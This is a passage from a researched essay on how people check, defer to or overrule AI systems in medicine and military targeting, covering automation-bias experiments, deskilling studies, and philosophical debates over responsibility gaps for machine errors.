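A weapon could follow the same rule, striking when its estimate is certain and referring other vehicles to an officer. But to build it, engineers would need many examples in which they knew both what the vehicle was and what officers had judged it to be, and armies seldom learn a vehicle's true identity. Decoys make the problem worse, because if a plywood launcher is convincing enough to produce a certain estimate, the weapon would strike it without consulting an officer.

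### Three policies for disagreement

A router assigns each case to a person or a machine before anyone compares their answers. In much of medicine, though, the doctor and the program both give an answer, and somebody has to decide what to do when the answers differ. Pozzi and colleagues, who described Dr. Parker's disagreement with a program over blood thinners, examine three policies for handling such disagreements.

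One option is for the clinician to defer to the program. This is quick and makes full use of a more accurate program. The researchers Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered this reasonable because a program has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated, and that deference encourages over-reliance and gives too little weight to clinical experience and to what patients report. Deference also leaves the clinician responsible for a decision they may be unable to explain. These problems are usually smaller for a diagnosis than for a choice of treatment.

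Another policy, which many official guidelines require, is to let the clinician overrule the program. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Overruling is fast, can stop a machine's error, and leaves no doubt about who decided. But the guidelines don't specify when a clinician should overrule the program, and a clinician can use this power to discard good advice. Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of such cases in medicine, so they used an example from Alton Towers, a theme park in England. In 2015 a human overruled a rollercoaster's computerized safety system there, and five people were seriously injured.

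*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that patients may make choices about their own lives that others think foolish, but a physician's freedom to decide exists to serve the patient. A physician may therefore overrule a program when they have reason to think its advice is not best for this patient, but has no right to ignore it if using it would serve the patient better. To exercise that judgement, physicians need enough information about the program, the skill to use its output, and a workplace where they can depart from it without pressure.

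The remaining policy, proposed by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, is to get a second physician's opinion whenever a program contradicts the first physician's initial diagnosis. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a program can't do. The drawbacks are delay, more work, and the chance that the second doctor proposes a third treatment. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel also acknowledge that a physician might look at the program's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. One remedy they suggest is a program that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

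In the earlier example, a machine is right 90 percent of the time, a clinician is right 80 percent of the time, and they disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. Always deferring to the machine gives 90 right answers, and always overruling it gives 80. If a second clinician, also right 80 percent of the time, settles the disagreements and makes independent errors, the total is about 93, but this requires 26 extra consultations. If the second clinician makes the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because they trained together, the total is 80 again. Asking a second clinician beats deferring to the machine only if that clinician is right in more than 69 percent of the disagreements. It also doesn't catch the 2 cases in 100 where the first clinician and the machine agree and are both wrong, a problem that Pozzi and colleagues think all three policies neglect.

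### Second opinions in breast screening

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the second-opinion policy on a large scale. British screening centres have two people read each mammogram and send disagreements to arbitration. The researchers took the records of 50,000 women, replaced the second reader with Google software, and had pairs drawn from a group of 22 readers arbitrate the disagreements. Overall accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53 percent, but total reading time still fell by an estimated 40 percent.

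The software recommended calling back 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it in 2,307 of those cases. They also overruled its recommendation to call back 93 women who did have cancer or who received a diagnosis within about three years. Most of these were cancers that the original screening had missed. Together, the software and the first reader had flagged 32 percent of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, but after arbitration 9 percent were still flagged.

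Whether the arbitrators overruled the software too often depends on how bad a missed chance of earlier diagnosis is compared with a needless recall. About 4 percent of the women in these overruled cases had a cancer to find, so recalling them all would have been better than recalling none only if a missed chance is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. Some people would say it is, but the software had marked only the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour had a recorded location, and a recall might not have found those tumours.

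### No standard protocol

Pozzi and colleagues reject all three policies as general rules and advise against any standard protocol. They propose that clinicians first work out where a disagreement comes from. If either the doctor or the program lacked evidence the other had, someone can supply it or repeat a test. If both had the same evidence but weighed the risks differently, the doctor might adjust the dose or refer the patient to a specialist. If they differ over what matters, the patient should be told. A disagreement can also be a warning that the case is uncertain, and a rule for settling it quickly would hide that.

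This is good advice when the doctor has an hour and the program's reasoning is visible. But an opaque program may give no clue to why its answer differs from the doctor's, and a doctor alone on a night shift still has to act. Without a protocol, the choice falls to whoever is on duty. A hospital could instead set a default for each task, such as deferring to the program on scans and overruling it on treatments, and let doctors depart from the default when they can identify the source of the disagreement.

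### Seconds to decide

Waiting for a person to decide can do harm, and that harm should count when choosing whether to refer a case. Pozzi and colleagues note that untreated clots in the lung can kill as many as 30 percent of patients, and that treatment has to be prompt. A second opinion that would improve the choice of drug might arrive too late to help.

Missile defence is the extreme case. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds. If an officer needs 30 seconds to examine it, 20 seconds remain to shoot it down. A missile three times as fast arrives in under 17 seconds, before the officer can decide. Referring the missile to the officer then has the same result as not defending the ship, and even a fairly error-prone machine may be better, provided it rarely fires at harmless aircraft.

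The argument is much weaker when people can do something safe in the meantime. A doctor can often monitor a patient while waiting for advice. The officer watching a suspected rocket launcher can hold fire and keep a drone above it. The launcher might escape or fire first, but the harm from waiting is usually smaller than the harm from doing nothing about an incoming missile. Attacking too soon could also kill the driver of a truck mistaken for a launcher.

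Urgency can also result from earlier decisions. Thompson's computer that launches nuclear missiles on warning has eight minutes to act only because planners want to launch before the enemy's warheads land. A country whose missiles could survive an attack could wait to find out whether there had been one. A commander who launches a hundred drones with two operators makes it impossible for anyone to examine each target. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI from 2018, says that people should make the final decision on matters that affect a person's life "where time and circumstance permit". Taken literally, that exempts anyone whose own earlier choices left too little time for a person to decide.

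A choice that creates urgency may still have been right. A ship may have to sail within range of missiles to protect other ships. But the commander then has to defend the plan itself, including its likely errors, and can't do so by pointing out that people would have been too slow to carry it out.

### Nobody available

Staff shortages support a similar argument. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30 percent fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and that forecasts put the shortfall at 40 percent by 2028. Sun and colleagues suggest that routers could help at night, when the doctors on duty may not be the right specialists. The prostate study suggests that centres short of radiologists might let a program read more scans alone and accept more biopsies as a result.

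For a patient who would otherwise see nobody, the program should be compared with no care. In the example of 1,000 scans, the program alone makes 48 errors, which may be far better than leaving the scans unread. If a clinician has time to read only half of the unclear scans, there are 36 errors. But if a health service could afford to have a clinician read all the unclear scans, there would be only 24, so using the program alone to avoid employing that clinician would add 24 errors. The money might save more lives elsewhere, in which case the service can say so and publish the figures.

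A patient who arrives tonight had no part in the staffing decision, and denying them a useful program would not correct it. But a program that covers a vacancy also makes the vacancy easier to tolerate. A health service could guard against this by letting the program act alone only until a set date, and by requiring managers who want an extension to show that they have tried to fill the post.

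## What happens when a person checks the machine

Hospitals and armies often defend giving work to a machine by saying that a person checks its output. Whether the check improves safety depends on how many of the machine's errors the person corrects and how many of its correct answers the person replaces with wrong ones.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A clinician reviews them all, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of the 950 correct readings. That leaves 44 errors (25 + 19), a small improvement for the work of reviewing 1,000 scans. If the clinician wrongly changes 4 percent of the correct readings, there are 63 errors, and patients would be better off without the check. In general, checking reduces errors only if

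*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*,

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly changes. For a clinician who corrects half of the errors, *w* must be below 2.6 percent. If the program's error rate falls to 1 percent, *w* must be about 0.5 percent or less. The better the machine, the more sparing its checker has to be.

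An officer who reviews strikes has more room for mistakes, because a veto can only stop a strike. Suppose hitting the wrong target is ten times as bad as sparing the right one, and 5 percent of proposed strikes would hit the wrong target. An officer who stops half of those bad strikes can refuse up to 26 percent of the good ones and still do more good than harm. This makes a human veto over strikes easier to justify than a power to rewrite diagnoses, as long as officers do stop bad strikes.

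### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) explains that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, with confusing displays and too little training. It also cites a 1999 laboratory study in which 39 of 40 participants followed wrong instructions from a computer, although they could have checked them against other information.

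Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, so even they misrated more than half of these mammograms. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the product did not exist.

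Language models have a similar effect on diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in how to use and criticize AI. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

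Both groups had advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice made a correct decision much more likely, but wrong advice led to lower accuracy than no advice.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often the physicians would have caught a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

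Accurate machines may be the hardest to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A radiologist who has seen a program get 500 scans right has little reason to look hard at the next one. Improving the program reduces its errors, but a person may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

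### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct advice. Researchers call this *under-reliance* or *algorithm aversion*, and it helps explain some disappointing early results with language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and randomly assigned half of them a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained almost none of its advantage.

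The physicians may have rejected good answers or not known how to ask for them. Results since that 2024 trial of GPT-4 are somewhat better. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in physicians' performance, and other work suggests larger benefits when physicians have AI training or the model is part of a joint workflow.

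A 2023 experiment with radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues suggests another cause. The radiologists gave a program's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, and the researchers concluded that it was usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the program alone than to a radiologist with the program's help. The chest X-rays that Sun and colleagues used to test their router fit this pattern, since radiologists who saw the program's readings were hardly more accurate than the program alone.

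Under-reliance on a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The screen did not show how its altitude was changing, so they would have had to calculate this from successive readings in the middle of a battle.

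### Choosing targets in a simulation

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes, one with 135 students and one with 423 people online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

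The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the student experiment and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from about 72 to 54 percent among the students, and from 65 to 41 percent online. Participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

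Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust AI. Participants did trust a useless adviser, but they had little chance of discovering that it was useless. Nobody told them which answers were right, and the robot said that it could process such images but could also make mistakes. Suppose a participant who is right 72 percent of the time works with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they should disagree in about 4 rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in 6, and few people would notice the difference. The participants' only contrary evidence was a faint memory, and their average reported confidence in it was about 55 out of 100. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that people can't check a machine without feedback or independent information than to the claim that people ignore plain evidence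 of its errors.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people a task they could sometimes solve without help. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw an opinion attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The opinion was randomly right or wrong.

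People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident. But switching is not always a mistake, because participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has reportedly "undergone extensive testing".

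### People with military training

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could verify the answer from the picture. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the others. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone thorough testing, while the comparison group's switching hardly varied with that information.

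The cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the others. A statistical adjustment can't completely remove that advantage, because five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The comparison also mixes a 2022 survey with a 2025 one, so it can't show that military training made the difference.

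Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates under-reliance. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent = 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

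Machines can influence soldiers' values as well as their factual judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. Almost the same share changed with the robot (49 percent) as with the human (48 percent). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

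The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, and cadets who received advice may have thought the researchers expected them to respond to it. Still, the results suggest that when software supplies the facts and an officer is supposed to supply the values, the officer may take the values from the software too.

These experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size in real operations. Holbrook and colleagues did not design their task to resemble military targeting. Real analysts have training, colleagues and often several sources, and the cadets' results suggest that studies of lay participants may overstate how often analysts accept errors. But analysts also work, sometimes for months, with machines that are usually right, and under pressure that no online survey reproduces. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military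 Domain*, notes that high-stress situations increase uncritical deference. To learn how often its own officers accept errors, an army would have to test them with its own software, in long exercises with planted mistakes.

### The moral buffer

A person can have the information needed to stop a strike and still not feel responsible for stopping it. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a *moral buffer*, which lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Part of the distance is physical, since an operator may launch a missile from a thousand miles away and see the result only on a screen. The machine's apparent authority adds to the distance, because an operator who thinks the computer is making the decision can approve its recommendation without feeling responsible for the harm.

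Cummings describes APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a very sick patient would be futile. Its designers meant it only to give advice. But if it keeps predicting accurately, overworked staff may start to treat its output as the decision, and a doctor can then believe that the computer turned off the life support. Another example is a military tool for planning missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings thought this made planning deaths feel too much like a game.

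The main experimental support for the moral buffer is indirect. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience in the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone else. Cummings reports that 70 percent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 percent did when they could not. Milgram's participants obeyed a person, not a computer, and artillery crews and bomber pilots were distant from their victims long before targeting software existed. More direct evidence comes from a study of 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. None of these studies measured how much an interface changes an officer's willingness to approve a strike, so the moral buffer is more a plausible hypothesis than an established effect.

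A display that shows only a marker labelled "rocket launcher, 96 percent" hides both the people on the road and the evidence about the vehicle. Live video with an estimate of how many people are nearby would help the officer check the target and would make the consequences of approving a strike harder to ignore.

### Losing the skill to check

A clinician who relies on a machine for years may become worse at noticing its mistakes. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these procedures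 before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards.

The study was observational and can't show that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods.

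For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori (who had also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues planned a test in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in each phase.

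| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse in the last phase than in the first. This is better evidence than the Polish study, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Most doctors had used the software for only about 100 procedures, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after they stopped using it. It is still unknown whether years of use erode skill.

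People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also applied the bias to ambiguous images. A checker who has learned a machine's bias will tend to miss the errors it causes.

### Which remedies have helped

A common proposal is to have the person judge before seeing the machine's answer. This gives an organization a record of the person's independent judgment and keeps the machine's answer from shaping their first look at the case. But Holbrook's participants all judged first and still usually switched when the robot disagreed. The study had no comparison group that saw the robot's opinion first, so it can't show whether judging first helped a little or not at all. There is better evidence for the broader idea of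 making people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which this reduced overtrust.

Warning people when an answer is doubtful has stronger support in medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 AI-trained physicians were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

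The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the physicians in effect had a second opinion from other machines. That is useful if the other models recognize the error. But researchers planted the errors in this trial, and other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case the light could be green despite the mistake.

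Explanations have mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist specific claims to compare with the scan, such as the position of a shadow, whereas a list can make a wrong diagnosis look well considered without offering anything to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations in general do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and this difference may be why.

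The effect of training is hard to assess because few studies compare trained people with similar untrained ones. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, and their scores still fell 14 points when the advice was flawed, so a course of that length is not enough protection, though they might have lost more without it. The nine-country survey suggests that a little familiarity with AI could increase reliance. Practice at the task itself may help more than lessons about AI, if skill at recognizing aircraft is what protected the West Point cadets.

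Making people answerable for their decisions has also worked in the laboratory. Cummings describes a 2000 flight-simulation study in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation-bias errors and did the task better overall. Changing the machine's appearance had much less effect. In Holbrook's online experiment, people reversed their identifications in 68 percent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid robot and in 65 percent with a plain device that answered in a text box.

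### What an effective check needs

Bode warns that a person placed at the end of an automated process may provide only the appearance of control. Time is the easiest requirement to check. A physician who signs 200 prescription renewals in an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to notice a wildly wrong dose but not to read a patient's history. If a proper review takes three minutes, the physician can do 20 an hour, and a clinic that needs 200 reviewed an hour must hire more physicians or admit that the program is deciding most of them.

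The checker also needs information that did not come from the machine. For a prescription renewal, this could be the patient's own account or a recent blood-pressure reading. For a strike, it could be the original video and a report from a sensor that the targeting program did not use. More time won't help an analyst who sees only the program's label.

People who check a machine have to keep up their own skill, and they can't notice it declining if they never work unaided. A hospital can have radiologists read some scans without the program and compare their results with later diagnoses. It can also mix in old scans that the program is known to have misread and count how many of the errors the radiologists catch. Armies can run both kinds of test in exercises, where they know what every vehicle is.

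Finally, the checker must be free to refuse. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organization and not from the operator's bias. Accepting is also the easier choice, even when the evidence is against it, if a physician has to write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, or if an officer's commander asks about every refusal and never about an approval. Asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals too would remove some of the pressure to accept. Recording how often each checker refuses would also help. If a reviewer has approved thousands of recommendations and refused none, the machine may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking, and planted errors can show which is true.

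## Who answers for a machine's mistake

When a person approves a machine's fatal mistake, others will ask who is responsible, and they can mean several things by that. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims of reliability among the reasons.

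The machine and everyone whose work made the overdoses possible *caused* the harm, but one can cause harm without doing wrong. A person is *to blame* only if they had some influence over the outcome, could have known what might happen, and were free to act differently. Someone can *owe compensation* without being to blame, as an employer may have to pay for an employee's accident. People may also have to *explain themselves* even when nobody did wrong, because the patients' families deserve to know what happened.

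Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI can make decisions harder to explain and, separately, make it harder to assign blame for them. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain even a correct diagnosis to the patient. Most of the philosophical debate has been about blame. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, although someone seemingly should be.

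### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions tell users what a product will do, and so give them control over it. Matthias argues that machines that learn break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
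2. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so its makers can't predict or check everything it will do.
3. Its users can't do so either, especially if it works too fast for them or has information they lack.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines and so must adapt its moral practices and laws. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it raises more false alarms. Matthias thinks they are not to blame for a false alarm if they disclosed the program's limits. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, which is to serve places that have no expert.

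But this looks more like a justified risk than a loss of control. The designers chose which error to make more common, and they could estimate how often it would happen. Matthias objects that a statistic can't rule out an error in a particular case. That is true, but people often answer for risks without knowing whom they will harm, as drivers do when they speed past a school. Matthias's argument is also weaker for programs that developers stop training before release. These programs may still give answers that are impossible to explain, but their rules don't change in the clinic.

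*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war and draws a stronger conclusion. Its first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Without that responsibility, Sparrow argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and considers who could be responsible.

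The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commander seems a better candidate, since officers who fire artillery accept responsibility for shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders don't determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander for its choices.

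The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding it responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war would still put someone in danger. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do.

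The case against blaming the commander depends on a very strong kind of autonomy. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. That comparison still fits a drone that mistakes drainpipes for rocket tubes, because the drone has misclassified an object while working toward a goal people gave it. It fits even if nobody can explain why the software made the mistake.

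### Accepting a risk and supervising a machine

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the example of child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller think Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to do it. In the same way, a commander who deploys an unfit weapon is responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

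A well-tested weapon may kill a civilian even when a careful commander deploys it. Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame for such a death, and they compare it to the collapse of a properly built bridge in a flood expected once in 300 years. Under their proposal, public authorities would set the reliability a weapon must achieve, engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it within set limits. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Nobody would be to blame for the few errors the standard allows, though someone might still owe compensation.

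Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that today's machines act independently at all. If an adult robs a bank with a child who carries the gun and does most of the work, the adult is responsible because the adult started and supervised the robbery. Nyholm thinks officers and engineers have a similar relationship to a military robot, because officers set its goals and can stop using it, while engineers update it. Nyholm would determine who is most responsible by asking who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works.

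These are good questions, but they can have different answers. If a drone loses radio contact, the officer who launched it chose its goal and its engineers understand how it works, but nobody can observe or stop it. Being able to withdraw a weapon after a bad strike also doesn't give anyone control over that strike. But Nyholm shows that unpredictability alone is no excuse, since a person who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that behaves at random is responsible for the damage it causes.

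Institutions can also decide in advance who will pay. Since 1988, a US fund has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund could cover injuries from medical software. It would compensate injured people but not settle who was to blame, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can count on avoiding blame have less reason to prevent harm. Charging each developer according to the injuries its software caused would give developers more reason to prevent harm than charging them all the same amount.

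### Fewer deaths and nobody to blame

According to a philosophical argument published in 2023, the responsibility gap is the lesser problem. Victims could have a claim to compensation even if nobody did wrong, because compensation, unlike punishment, does not require blame. The harder question is how much harm people should accept to keep it possible to do justice afterwards.

Suppose human crews would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and investigators could fairly blame someone for 40 of those deaths. An autonomous weapon would wrongly kill 50 in the same campaign, and nobody would be to blame for any of those deaths.

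Sparrow's condition rules out the weapon, which would mean 50 more deaths. Matthias favors using it and finding new ways to deal with the deaths that remain. Nyholm would probably reject the description of the case, because he would hold the officers who deployed and supervised the weapon responsible for what it did. But they might be responsible only for taking a justified risk, and then there would be nobody to punish.

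Simpson and Müller would allow the weapon provided that it reduces the risk to the civilians it endangers and that this risk is as low as the technology allows. If a better sensor would cut the deaths from 50 to 30, the army would have to fit it. How the risk is distributed also matters. If deaths fell from 80 to 20 in one district but rose from 20 to 30 in another, the total would halve, but people in the second district could reasonably object that the army had made others safer at their expense.

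The 2023 argument also supports using an autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer people. The argument is that justice for victims has value in itself, so if two weapons would kill about equally many people, an army should choose the one that leaves someone accountable. But we hold people to account because victims had a right not to be harmed, and it would be perverse to accept more violations of that right in order to have someone to punish.

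This seems right as long as the number of deaths stays at 50. Investigations are one way armies discover that something has changed. If nobody has to explain the 50 deaths, the army may not notice when a software update or a new kind of decoy raises the number to 120. Having someone who must explain the deaths is therefore more important for safety than having someone to punish.

### The doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer

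In a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that a doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby injured them. The main dispute is usually whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful practitioner would have. American juries decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

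According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts think a doctor who follows a program's wrong advice remains responsible for the final decision and for using the advice appropriately. The doctor is legally safest if the advice matched standard care, so some legal scholars feared that the law would discourage doctors from accepting unusual but better recommendations.

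A doctor who rejects a program's correct advice has traditionally had a defence if they gave standard care. Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* made this point in 2021, but added that the defence could disappear if using the program became part of standard care. Experiments suggest that jurors may already hold the rejection against the doctor.

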